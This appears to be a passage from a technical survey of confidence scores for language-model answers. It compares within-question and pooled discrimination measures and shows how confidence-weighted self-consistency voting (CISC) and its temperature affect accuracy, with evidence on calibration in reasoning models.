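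With more questions, same-question pairs have almost no effect on the average. With 100 questions like these instead of two, such pairs would make up 0.2% of the total. They made up about 1% in Zhou and colleagues' data, so one score based on token probabilities had a pooled AUROC of 0.80 even though its $A_{\text{same}}$ was only 0.58.

### Comparing only answers to the same question

Within-Question Discrimination (WQD), which Taubenfeld and colleagues introduced, drops the pairs from different questions:

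$$\text{WQD} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{i \in R_q^+} \sum_{j \in R_q^-} \mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j]}{\sum_q |R_q^+|\,|R_q^-|}$$

where $R_q^+$ is the set of right answers to question $q$ and $R_q^-$ the set of wrong ones. The alternative is to calculate an AUROC for each question separately and average them:

$$\overline{\text{AUROC}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\text{AUROC}_q$$

where $Q$ contains only the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Iwase and colleagues use this version. In the example, every answer to a question has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 for both questions and 0.5 on average. That is no better than guessing, which is why the score can't help a vote.

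Besides treating ties differently, the two measures give questions different weights. With 30 sampled answers, a question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers provides 225 right-wrong pairs, while a question with one right answer provides 29. WQD adds up pairs across questions, so the evenly split question counts almost eight times as much. If the AUROC is 0.8 on the evenly split question and 0.4 on the other, weighting by pairs gives 0.75 and the plain average gives 0.60. Zhou and colleagues calculated both versions, and for one Gemma 4 model the pair-weighted value was 0.50 and the plain average 0.57. Weighting by pairs emphasises questions where the vote is close, which is probably where scores can help most. The plain average gives a lot of influence to questions where the AUROC depends on the score of a single answer.

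Neither within-question measure depends on calibration or on the size of the difference between scores. A score that gives 0.6 to every right answer in the example and 0.5 to every wrong one would do as well on both measures as a score that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one.

| Measure | 0.95 for easy, 0.05 for hard | 0.6 for right, 0.5 for wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.45 |
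| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.205 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.95 | 1 |
| WQD as printed | 0% | 100% |
| AUROC averaged per question | 0.5 | 1 |

The confidence score that can't distinguish between two answers to the same question gets a better ECE and Brier score than the other one, which identifies every right answer but is badly scaled.

However, even perfect ranking doesn't guarantee that a score improves the vote. If the 19 wrong answers to the hard question are identical, their weights add up to 9.5, against 0.6 for the right one. In a milder example from Zhou and colleagues, one right answer with a weight of 2 loses to four identical wrong answers with a weight of 1 each. The size of the differences between scores affects the vote, but WQD doesn't measure it, so 0.51 against 0.50 counts the same as 0.99 against 0.01. Wider gaps also seem to be a more reliable sign of which answer is right. Taubenfeld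 and colleagues found that, for Gemma 2 9B on MATH, the right answer in a pair had the higher P(True) score more often when the gap between the two scores was wider.

### Which measure predicts a better vote

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared these measures with how much each score helped in a weighted vote. They sampled 30 answers per question from their nine instruction-tuned models on four datasets. The saving in the table is the average reduction in samples when a weighted vote over ten answers replaces a plain vote of equal accuracy.

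| Score | Saving | WQD | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.182 | 0.030 |
| Probability of the text | 31% | 59.0% | 0.192 | 0.090 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.173 | 0.046 |
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 10% | 52.2% | 0.187 | 0.005 |

The ECE and Brier values were calculated after temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted constant. With a constant of 2, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. This corrects general overconfidence but leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

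WQD ranks the four scores in the same order as their savings, but neither ECE nor the Brier score does. P(True) has the highest WQD and the largest saving, while the stated 0/1 score has the lowest ECE and the smallest saving. Good calibration doesn't imply a small saving, though, since P(True) ranks second on both ECE and the Brier score. The 0/1 score's ECE is probably very low partly because the score has only two values, which a single fitted constant can bring much closer to the observed accuracy.

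Four scores are too few to establish that WQD predicts voting gains. A measure unrelated to voting would put four scores in the right order one time in 24, and two of the savings here are almost equal (30% and 31%).

The results for individual datasets are less favourable to WQD. The table below shows the P(True) results of Taubenfeld and colleagues, averaged over the nine models.

| Dataset | WQD | Saving |
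|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 68% | 53% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 64% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 60% | 47% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 57% | 47% |

MATH has the second-highest WQD but the smallest saving. The saving also depends on how often the vote is close and whether the wrong answers match, so WQD looks more useful for choosing between scores on the same questions than for predicting how much voting will improve on a new set of questions.

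### Ties

The printed formula for WQD counts a pair only if the right answer has a strictly higher score, while AUROC gives half a point for a tie. The easy-and-hard example therefore has a WQD of 0% and an average AUROC of 0.5, even though both values describe the same uninformative scores.

The way ties are counted matters most for stated scores, because they tie so often. Suppose a model rates its answers 0 or 1, and on a typical question it gives a 1 to 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer scores higher in 18% of pairs, lower in 8%, and the same in 74%. The strict formula gives 18%, counting ties as half gives 55%, and leaving tied pairs out gives 69%. P(True) scores can also tie, but they take many more values, so the way ties are counted usually matters less.

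Taubenfeld and colleagues' reported numbers don't fit the strict formula well. The researchers describe 50% as the chance level, which is correct only if ties count as half or there are no ties. Under the strict formula, a WQD of 52.2% for the 0/1 score would mean that in more than half of all pairs, the model wrote 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. A score that good should save more than 10% of the samples. It seems more likely that their code counted ties as half, broke them at random or dropped them.

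Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a rule for ties. Before comparing a published WQD with an AUROC, readers should check how the code handles ties or recalculate both from the raw scores. For voting, counting a tie as half a point is sensible because two answers with the same score get the same weight.

### Similar calibration, different discrimination

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a case in which scores with similar calibration errors differed widely in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, on factual questions and mathematics. They compared three sources of confidence:

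- a label the model chose from five, ranging from "certain" to "no idea", which they converted to a probability
- a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations before it starts to answer
- agreement among ten sampled answers.

To separate calibration from discrimination, they split the Brier score into three parts, a technique that comes from weather forecasting:

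$$\text{Brier} \approx \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \bar{y}\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the share of right answers overall. Reliability is a squared form of calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when some bins contain mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is the same for every score. In the easy-and-hard example, reliability is 0, resolution is $0.45^2 = 0.2025$ and uncertainty is 0.25, which gives the Brier score of 0.0475 again.

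Over all test questions, ECE was 0.036 for the labels, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, and the differences were within the margin of error. But each source had valid scores for a different set of questions, so Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 842 questions that had valid scores from all three.

| Source | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
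|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

With ten bins, the stated labels and the probe have almost the same calibration error, but the probe has about 60% more resolution. With fifteen bins, the probe looks clearly worse calibrated than the labels, although the scores have not changed. Agreement has the highest calibration error but the best Brier score, because it has twice the resolution of the labels.

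The stated labels are well calibrated mainly because, after rescaling, they stay close to the overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the rescaled value never exceeded 0.5. A weather forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is well calibrated in the same way.

The resolution values are probably too high for all three sources. Ghosh and colleagues rescaled the scores separately for each combination of model and question set, so a score can gain resolution just by reflecting which set a question came from. They saw a similar effect in the correlation between stated confidence and the probe, which rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after rescaling.

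High resolution doesn't necessarily make a score useful for voting, because resolution compares answers across questions, while voting chooses between answers to the same question. For example, an answer's agreement score is its share of the votes, so weighting the votes by agreement always gives the same winner as a plain vote.

The study also shows that a test result applies only to the prompt that produced the scores. Besides the five labels, Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100. Separately, they let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. If the three formats measured the same thing, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The rank correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing. Of the 15,000 numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which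 limits how well they can rank the questions.

### A checklist for a test

- Count the questions that have both right and wrong samples. Only these can contribute to a within-question measure, and a strong model may leave few of them. When Althoubi switched on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, the number of MATH-500 problems with at least two wrong answers out of eight fell from 117 to 25. A comparison with an across-question measure should use the same questions for both. Zhou and colleagues measured how well a score ranked questions by the model's accuracy on them, and the result fell from 0.74 to 0.67 when they kept only the mixed questions.

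- Resample whole questions to get confidence intervals. Thirty answers to one question are not thirty independent observations. The usual method, a cluster bootstrap, draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each question drawn, recalculates the measure, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two scores, calculate the difference between them in every round. Taubenfeld and colleagues resampled about 150,000 rows for their voting results, which matches one row per model and question. This treats nine models' results on the same question as independent, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

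- Check the grader, especially for a bias related to length. Suppose a grader tends to mark long answers wrong by mistake, and the model also gives long answers low scores. The AUROC then rises because the score predicts the grader's errors. Althoubi avoids this by grading on an exact match of the final answer, after putting numbers and option letters in a standard form. Automatic grading can still fail on formatting. In a human check of 200 labels by Ghosh and colleagues, all five errors were correct mathematics answers marked wrong for this reason. Iwase and colleagues replaced the models' own grading with that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on a set of olympiad science questions 9% to 17% of the labels changed. For one model, the AUROC of the score they propose rose from 0.63 to 0.73, although it stayed on the same side of its best rival in all twelve comparisons.

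- Tune on separate questions. This applies to the prompt, the rescaling constant and the choice among several scores. Taubenfeld and colleagues set aside 10% of their data to tune the weighting of votes. Althoubi's test is stricter, because it fits everything on MATH-500 and evaluates on four other benchmarks. Trying many combinations also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and at the usual 5% level about 14 would look significant by chance.

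- Report how many answers have no valid score and how many pairs tie. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* calls the share of answers with a valid score "coverage" and gives it alongside the other measures.

- Test the decision as well as the score. If the score is meant for voting, run the weighted vote and compare it with a plain one on the same samples. If it is meant for abstaining, measure accuracy on the answers the system keeps, together with the share it keeps.

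## How to weight votes by confidence: the CISC procedure

CISC exaggerates the differences between a model's confidence scores, then adds up the scores for each answer. A model often gives its right and wrong answers to a question almost equal scores, so simply adding the raw scores would produce totals close to an ordinary vote count.

### The algorithm

Taubenfeld and colleagues designed the method so that it could replace plain majority voting without other changes to a system. For one question, it works as follows:

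1. Sample $m$ traces and extract the final answer $a_i$ from each, writing equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 in the same form.
2. Append a short prompt to each finished trace and read off a confidence score $c_i$.
3. Turn the scores into weights with a softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/T}}$$

4. Add up the weights for each answer and return the answer with the largest total:

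$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\, w_i$$

Token probabilities are produced with the same softmax function, but this $T$ is separate from the sampling temperature. The denominator is the same for every sample, so it doesn't affect which answer wins. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 0.1 to every score multiplies every $e^{c_i/T}$ by the same factor. In code, it is safest to subtract the highest score from every score first, because a small $T$ can otherwise produce numbers too large to store.

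For P(True), the scoring prompt begins "Now I will rate my confidence in the proposed answer" and asks for a 0 or a 1. It ends with an open bracket so that the next token should be the digit, and the score is the probability the model assigns to 1. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose digits over "True" and "False" because some benchmark questions have those words as answers, which seemed to confuse the models. The bracket and the digit are separate tokens in all nine of their models, but this is worth checking before using the prompt on another model.

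Scoring adds little computation because the software caches the intermediate results for each token the model reads or writes. The scoring prompt comes after the question, the trace and the answer, so their cached results can be reused. The model only has to process about 20 new tokens and write one, while the question and trace usually contain hundreds. Taubenfeld and colleagues put the length of the scoring prompt at less than 5% of the text before it. Even at 5%, ten scored samples would take only as much computation as 10.5 unscored ones.

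This advantage disappears if the program scores each answer in a fresh prompt. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) used a scoring prompt that repeats the question, options, trace and answer, then asks the model to think step by step. Scoring took up 77% of all tokens, so 20 scored samples used as many tokens as 87 plain ones. The difference in price is smaller where input tokens are cheaper than output tokens.

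### How T decides the winner

Suppose five samples give the answers A, A, A, B and B, with scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.96. A plain vote returns A. The table shows the result at several values of $T$, with weights scaled so that a score of 0.90 counts as one vote.

| T | Votes for a sample scored 0.97 | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 2.98 | 2.13 | A |
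| 0.2 | 1.42 | 2.90 | 2.77 | A |
| 0.1 | 2.01 | 2.82 | 3.84 | B |
| 0.05 | 4.06 | 2.67 | 7.38 | B |
| 0.01 | 1,097 | 2.14 | 1,500 | B |

The winner changes at a $T$ of about 0.18. As $T$ grows, the weights become equal and CISC turns into plain majority voting. As $T$ approaches 0, the sample with the highest score alone determines the answer.

We can't choose $T$ from the five scores alone. If a gap of 0.07 in score between two of this model's answers usually means that the higher-scoring one is right, B is the better choice. If gaps of that size are mostly noise, the majority answer is safer. We can only find out by trying different values of $T$ on questions with known answers.

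Tuning needs no extra calls to the model once the answers and scores are stored. The program recalculates the weighted vote for each value of $T$ on a grid and keeps the value that gives the highest accuracy. Taubenfeld and colleagues searched from 0.0001 to 10,000. The grid should include some very large values, which amount to plain voting, in case the scores are useless.

A few dozen labelled questions are too few to choose $T$, because most questions have the same winning answer at every $T$ and so don't help to compare values. If the choice of $T$ changes the winner on 5% of questions, a set of 200 will contain only about ten that help.

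There is a known best rule for a simpler kind of vote. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, recount a result by Nitzan and Paroush from 1982 for independent voters who choose between two options. If voter $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, the best weight is the log-odds:

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If we treat the five scores as these probabilities, A gets 6.39 and B gets 6.65, so B wins. But the rule requires the true probabilities, and P(True) only roughly estimates them. Samples from one model also tend to share its misconceptions, so they aren't fully independent. CISC isn't claimed to be optimal in this sense. Its softmax has a single constant, which the user can tune to how informative the scores are.

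### When weighting can rescue a minority answer

Take a question with one right and one wrong answer in play, and let $s$ be the share of samples that are right. Let $\bar{w}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{w}_{\text{wrong}}$ be the mean weights of right and wrong samples for this question. With many samples, the total for the right answer is close to $m s\,\bar{w}_{\text{right}}$ and the total for the wrong one is close to $m(1-s)\,\bar{w}_{\text{wrong}}$. The right answer therefore wins if

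$$s\,\bar{w}_{\text{right}} > (1-s)\,\bar{w}_{\text{wrong}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > \frac{\bar{w}_{\text{wrong}}}{\bar{w}_{\text{right}} + \bar{w}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

With equal weights, the threshold is one half, as in a plain vote. If right samples weigh twice as much as wrong ones on average, the right answer needs only a third of the samples. At a ratio of 1.05 to 1, it still needs 48.8%, so weighting changes the result only when the plain vote is nearly tied. Iwase and colleagues prove a threshold of the same form for a different weight, based on how often an answer reappears when the model rewrites the last part of its trace.

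Weighting can also make CISC choose a wrong answer when a plain count would have chosen the right one. If each wrong sample on a question weighs twice as much as each right one, the right answer needs more than two thirds of the samples to win.

The formula helps explain why a low $T$ is useful and why $T$ can be too low. Suppose every right sample has a score of 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90. With raw scores as weights, the ratio is 1.06 to 1 and the threshold is 0.486. At $T = 0.05$, the ratio rises to 2.7 to 1 and the threshold drops to 0.27. In practice, however, the scores of right and wrong samples overlap. At a very low $T$, nearly all the weight goes to the highest scores, so a single overconfident mistake can outweigh all the right samples.

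When there are several wrong answers, the right one only needs more total weight than the heaviest of them. Suppose the right answer has 25% of the samples and two wrong answers have 45% and 30%. If right samples get twice the weight of wrong ones, the totals are in the proportion 50 to 45 to 30, and the right answer wins. If all the wrong samples gave the same answer, the right answer would lose by 50 to 75.

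Taubenfeld and colleagues give an example of how many samples weighting could save. A model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A plain vote needs about 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy (with 41, the exact figure is 90.3%). Now let every right sample count double. With seven samples, the right answer wins if at least three are right, because three right samples count as six votes against four. The probability of this is

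$$1 - 0.4^7 - 7(0.6)(0.4^6) - 21(0.6^2)(0.4^5) = 0.904$$

so seven samples do the work of about 40. (Five samples do slightly better, at 91.3%, because two right samples then beat three wrong ones by four votes to three. With six, two right samples only tie with four wrong ones, and accuracy dips to 89.0%.)

The example assumes that every right sample gets twice the weight of every wrong one. In the real data, the right answer had the higher P(True) in only about 62% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, so the savings are much smaller.

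### What the original study found

The nine instruction-tuned models were Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3, 14 and 72 billion) and Mistral (8, 22 and 123 billion). Taubenfeld and colleagues tested them on 1,320 questions from GSM8K, 5,000 each from MATH and MMLU-Pro, and 5,761 from BIG-Bench Hard. To estimate accuracy with a budget of five or ten samples, they drew 500 random sets of that size from the 30 answers to each question, ran the vote on each set and averaged the results. They fitted one $T$ for each combination of model and score, using 10% of the questions, pooled across the four datasets.

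With P(True) as the confidence score, CISC with ten samples matched the accuracy of a plain vote with 18.6 samples on average, a saving of 46%. The accuracy gain in the table compares the two votes at the same number of samples. It is relative, so a gain of 1.1% would raise an accuracy of 70% to 70.8%.

| Score | Saving, 5 samples | Saving, 10 samples | Accuracy gain, 5 samples | Accuracy gain, 10 samples |
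|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 41% | 46% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Probability of the text | 22% | 31% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 22% | 30% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 18% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

All four scores helped on average, and P(True) helped most at both budgets. Allowing 5% extra for scoring reduces P(True)'s saving at ten samples from 46% to about 44%.

The savings look much more impressive than the accuracy gains because plain voting improves very slowly after the first few samples, so it can need ten extra votes to match a gain of half a percentage point. With a budget of ten samples, P(True) had its largest saving on GSM8K, where it raised accuracy by only 0.6%, and its smallest on MATH, where it raised accuracy by 2.0%. The saving matters most to someone who already runs large plain votes and wants to spend less, while someone with a fixed budget who wants more right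 answers can expect a modest gain in accuracy.

The measured savings also have a ceiling, because Taubenfeld and colleagues counted the number of plain votes needed to match CISC as 31 whenever 30 were not enough. With ten CISC samples, the measured saving cannot exceed $1 - 10/31$, or 68%. Many combinations of model and dataset reached this ceiling. With Gemma 2 9B on MATH, eight weighted samples did better than 30 plain ones. In such cases, the true saving could be much larger, or it may be that no number of plain votes would match CISC. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, use the same measure with 99 samples per question, which raises the ceiling for ten samples to about 90%.

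### How much the softmax adds

Taubenfeld and colleagues also ran the votes with raw scores as weights, and again with $T$ fixed at 1. The table shows the saving at ten samples.

| Score | Raw scores | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, tuned T |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 32% | 30% | 46% |
| Probability of the text | 24% | 23% | 31% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 20% | −1% | 30% |

Without tuning, the softmax does slightly worse than no softmax for the first two scores. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so at $T = 1$ one weight can be at most $e$ (about 2.7) times another, and typical ratios are much closer to 1.

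For the stated score, $T = 1$ with 30 samples lowered accuracy by 2.6% compared with plain voting. This is probably because the scores stayed on their original scale of 0 to 100, where a five-point gap gives one sample $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of another. A value of $T$ that works in one set-up can therefore be far off in another, even if the only difference is that one program divides the scores by 100.

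Picking the answer with the highest P(True), without any voting, did much worse than plain voting. With ten samples, its accuracy was 4.5% lower, and plain voting needed only 5.4 samples to match it. P(True) is evidently too noisy to choose an answer by itself.

The other rule used the scores only when a plain vote ended in a tie. This saved 27% of the samples at a budget of five and 28% at a budget of ten, with accuracy gains of 1.3% and 0.7%. So at five samples, breaking ties accounts for most of CISC's 1.6% accuracy gain. The simplest tie, between two samples with different answers, requires no tuning of $T$ because the higher score wins at any $T$.

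Ties are less common with 30 samples, but CISC with P(True) and a tuned $T$ still improved accuracy by 0.9%, compared with 0.4% using raw scores. With this many samples, most of the benefit probably comes from overturning narrow majorities, where a well-chosen $T$ matters most.

A later test by Petullo and colleagues also found small but consistent gains. They ran CISC with a stated confidence score from 0 to 1 on GPT-4o mini, two Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with 20 samples per question on five multiple-choice datasets. CISC beat plain voting in 24 of the 25 model-dataset pairs and tied in the other. The gains ranged from 0 to 1.6 percentage points and averaged 0.6.

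Petullo and colleagues searched for a separate $T$ for each model and dataset, which makes the consistency less surprising. If the scores are useless for one combination, the search can choose a high $T$ and stay close to plain voting, so large losses are unlikely. Both votes also used the same 20 samples, even though the scoring prompts made CISC use several times more compute. The results are evidence that stated scores contain some useful information, but not that this version of CISC is worth the extra compute.

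### A human check of 90 responses

To see what P(True) reflects, Taubenfeld and colleagues asked two doctoral students to look for weaknesses in 90 responses to MMLU-Pro questions from Qwen2.5 3B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Large. Each response came from a set of three for which CISC and plain voting chose different answers, and one of the two answers was right. The response had either the highest or the lowest score in its set. The students knew neither the scores nor the right answers.

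They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-scoring responses and 33% of the high-scoring ones. Two kinds of flaw account for most of the difference. In 38% of low-scoring responses and 13% of high-scoring ones, the model reached a result that matched none of the options and then picked one anyway. In 22% of low-scoring responses and 2% of high-scoring ones, it left a calculation unfinished, often because some data were missing. The model also sometimes considered several options without settling on one for a clear reason, but this was about equally common in both groups (11% of low-scoring responses and 16% of high-scoring ones).

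By design, half of the low-scoring responses were right and half were wrong, so the difference in flaws is not just a result of low-scoring answers being wrong more often. For the same reason, the check can't show how well the scores identify right answers. It does suggest that P(True) depends partly on problems visible in the text, such as a missing number. A trace that starts from a false assumption but completes its calculation and matches one of the options has neither flaw, and the check gives no reason to expect a low score for it.

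### Why earlier weighted votes failed

Before CISC, Wang and colleagues weighted votes by the length-adjusted probability of each sampled text, and accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as with plain voting. Two variants did much worse. The first left out the length adjustment, so each weight was the product of all the token probabilities in the text. These products vary enormously between samples, so a few samples dominate the vote. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 59.9%, not far above the 56.5% that the model reached with a single answer. The second variant averaged the length-adjusted weights for each answer instead of adding them, so the number of samples that agreed no longer counted, and accuracy fell to 22.1%.

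The first two of these votes resemble the extremes of $T$. Length-adjusted probabilities differ so little that the vote is almost a plain count, as with a very high $T$. Without the adjustment, the probabilities differ so much that the vote comes close to picking a single sample, as with a very low $T$. Wang and colleagues had no setting for trying anything in between.

In *SelfCheck*, Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to check whole solutions to 100 questions from MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. The model checked each solution step by step and concluded with "Correct", "Wrong" or "Not Sure". It nearly always chose "Correct". The average of its accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones was 55.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Votes weighted by its verdicts were about as accurate as plain votes.

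A more elaborate check by Miao and colleagues did help. For each step of a solution, the model identified the step's goal and the earlier information it needed, redid the step without seeing the original, and compared the two versions. Each contradiction lowered the solution's weight. With two solutions per question, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MathQA from 59.2% to 64.6%, but GPT-4 gained nothing on GSM8K (86.9% against 87.1%). Using two samples favours any score, because a plain vote chooses at random when they disagree. The method also needs several model calls per step, whereas CISC needs one short prompt per trace.

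Taubenfeld and colleagues attribute both failures to scores that were too similar. They argue that the small differences are still informative and that a softmax with the right $T$ can amplify them. Their results for the probability of the text support this, since tuning $T$ raised the saving at ten samples from 24% to 31%. But even the raw probabilities saved 24%, so similarity alone doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' result. Their use of 40 samples per question may also have mattered. In the CISC study, the accuracy gain from raw text probabilities shrank from 1.1% with five samples to 0.3% with 30, so a gain at 40 would be easy to miss.

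The softmax does little to address Miao and colleagues' objection. If a model replies "Correct" every time, all the scores are equal and no value of $T$ can separate them. It helps to read the probability of the reply instead of the reply itself, as P(True) does. CISC's own results are consistent with Miao and colleagues' view on this point, since weighting votes by the written 0 or 1 helped far less than weighting them by the probability of the 1.

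### Limits of the evidence

Choosing $T$ requires labelled data. Taubenfeld and colleagues used about 1,700 questions for tuning, from the same four datasets as the test questions. They didn't test whether a $T$ fitted on mathematics, say, also works on history. Petullo and colleagues warn that a badly chosen $T$ can make accuracy lower than with plain voting, and they leave to future research how to choose one without similar labelled questions. A user without labels can use raw P(True) scores, which kept about two thirds of the saving at ten samples, or use the scores only to break ties.

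All the gains above also come from models that write fairly short chains of thought. Reasoning models suit CISC better in one respect, because a 20-token scoring prompt adds proportionally less to a trace of several thousand tokens. This holds only if the software keeps the full trace in the conversation. For CISC to help, the scores must also still differ between right and wrong answers after the model has checked its own work at length. Althoubi tested 280 combinations, some with reasoning switched on, and no weighting method beat plain majority voting after correction for multiple comparisons.

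## Reasoning models: ranking answers to different questions

For abstaining or routing, a score only has to be higher on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong. Pooled AUROC measures almost exactly this. Most of the evidence for reasoning models concerns stated scores, and it is fairly encouraging, though it varies a lot by subject.

### Stated scores with and without reasoning

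*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two harder multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

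In a single prompt, the researchers told the model to solve the question, reason about its confidence, and then choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Three of the reasoning models rarely reasoned about their confidence on their own, so the researchers forced them to do so before the reasoning trace ended.

In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure, including AUROC. The table gives the AUROC for three of the pairs, with the non-reasoning model first.

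| Questions | Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill-Qwen | GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | EXAONE-3.5 / EXAONE-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.769 / 0.782 | 0.675 / 0.777 | 0.749 / 0.763 |
| NonambigQA | 0.720 / 0.749 | 0.643 / 0.721 | 0.721 / 0.743 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 0.806 / 0.842 | 0.794 / 0.783 | 0.676 / 0.776 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | 0.636 / 0.654 | 0.626 / 0.648 | 0.590 / 0.648 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 0.621 / 0.677 | 0.681 / 0.633 | 0.590 / 0.645 |
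| SuperGPQA, other | 0.522 / 0.537 | 0.516 / 0.572 | 0.567 / 0.542 |

The average gain in AUROC across these 18 comparisons is only about 0.03. With 1,000 questions, an AUROC near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.015, so a single gain like the one from 0.769 to 0.782 could easily be noise. The evidence that reasoning helps is how often the reasoning model scores higher. AUROC varies much more with the subject than with reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen reaches 0.842 on the mathematics in MMLU-Pro but only 0.537, barely better than guessing, on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA.

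Calibration improved more clearly. On TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.129 for Qwen2.5 to 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen. Qwen2.5 had put more than 80% of its answers in the confidence bins centred on 85% and 95%, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range. Better accuracy doesn't explain the improvement, since both models got about 72% of the questions right. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 had better scores than GLM-4 on all three measures despite its lower accuracy (57% against 64%).

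All three exceptions are AUROC values on multiple-choice questions. GLM-4 had a higher AUROC than GLM-Z1 on both mathematics sets, and EXAONE-3.5 had a higher one than EXAONE-Deep on the other SuperGPQA questions. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the non-reasoning models tended to state 95% when their result was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the nearest option and stated 85%. Two values are enough for a good AUROC if the lower one mostly goes to wrong answers.

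Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage. It is still useful to someone who only has multiple-choice questions, because a result that matches no option is a good reason for doubt. The two students who read responses for Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same flaw in many low-scoring answers. But open questions don't provide this clue, so an AUROC from a multiple-choice test may be too high an estimate for them.

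Reasoning seems to help mainly because the model tries out alternatives to its answer. Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning traces short at many points and had the model give its answer and confidence at each one. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, every time, but its confidence rose when it recalled that he had created the council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles as an alternative, and rose again when it rejected him. Over many questions, the calibration of reasoning models improved steadily as the trace got longer, while non-reasoning models showed no such trend. Telling a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little.

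### Better calibrated but still overconfident

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that reasoning models are overconfident. This is compatible with the finding of Yoon and colleagues, who asked whether a reasoning model's scores are better than those of a similar model without reasoning. Overconfidence means that a model's scores are higher than its accuracy, so a reasoning model's scores can be better than the other model's and still be far too high.

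Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models gave more accurate confidence scores than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the scores were still poor on some datasets. On the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions, the Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.416 for Qwen2.5 to 0.305 for R1-Distill-Qwen, from 0.459 to 0.348 between the GLM models, and from 0.441 to 0.385 between the EXAONE models. Assigning 0.5 to every answer would have scored 0.25, better than any of these models. On NonambigQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 0.195 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.288 for EXAONE-Deep. Even on TriviaQA, where R1-Distill-Qwen was nearly perfectly calibrated above 60%, it rarely gave a score below 55%.

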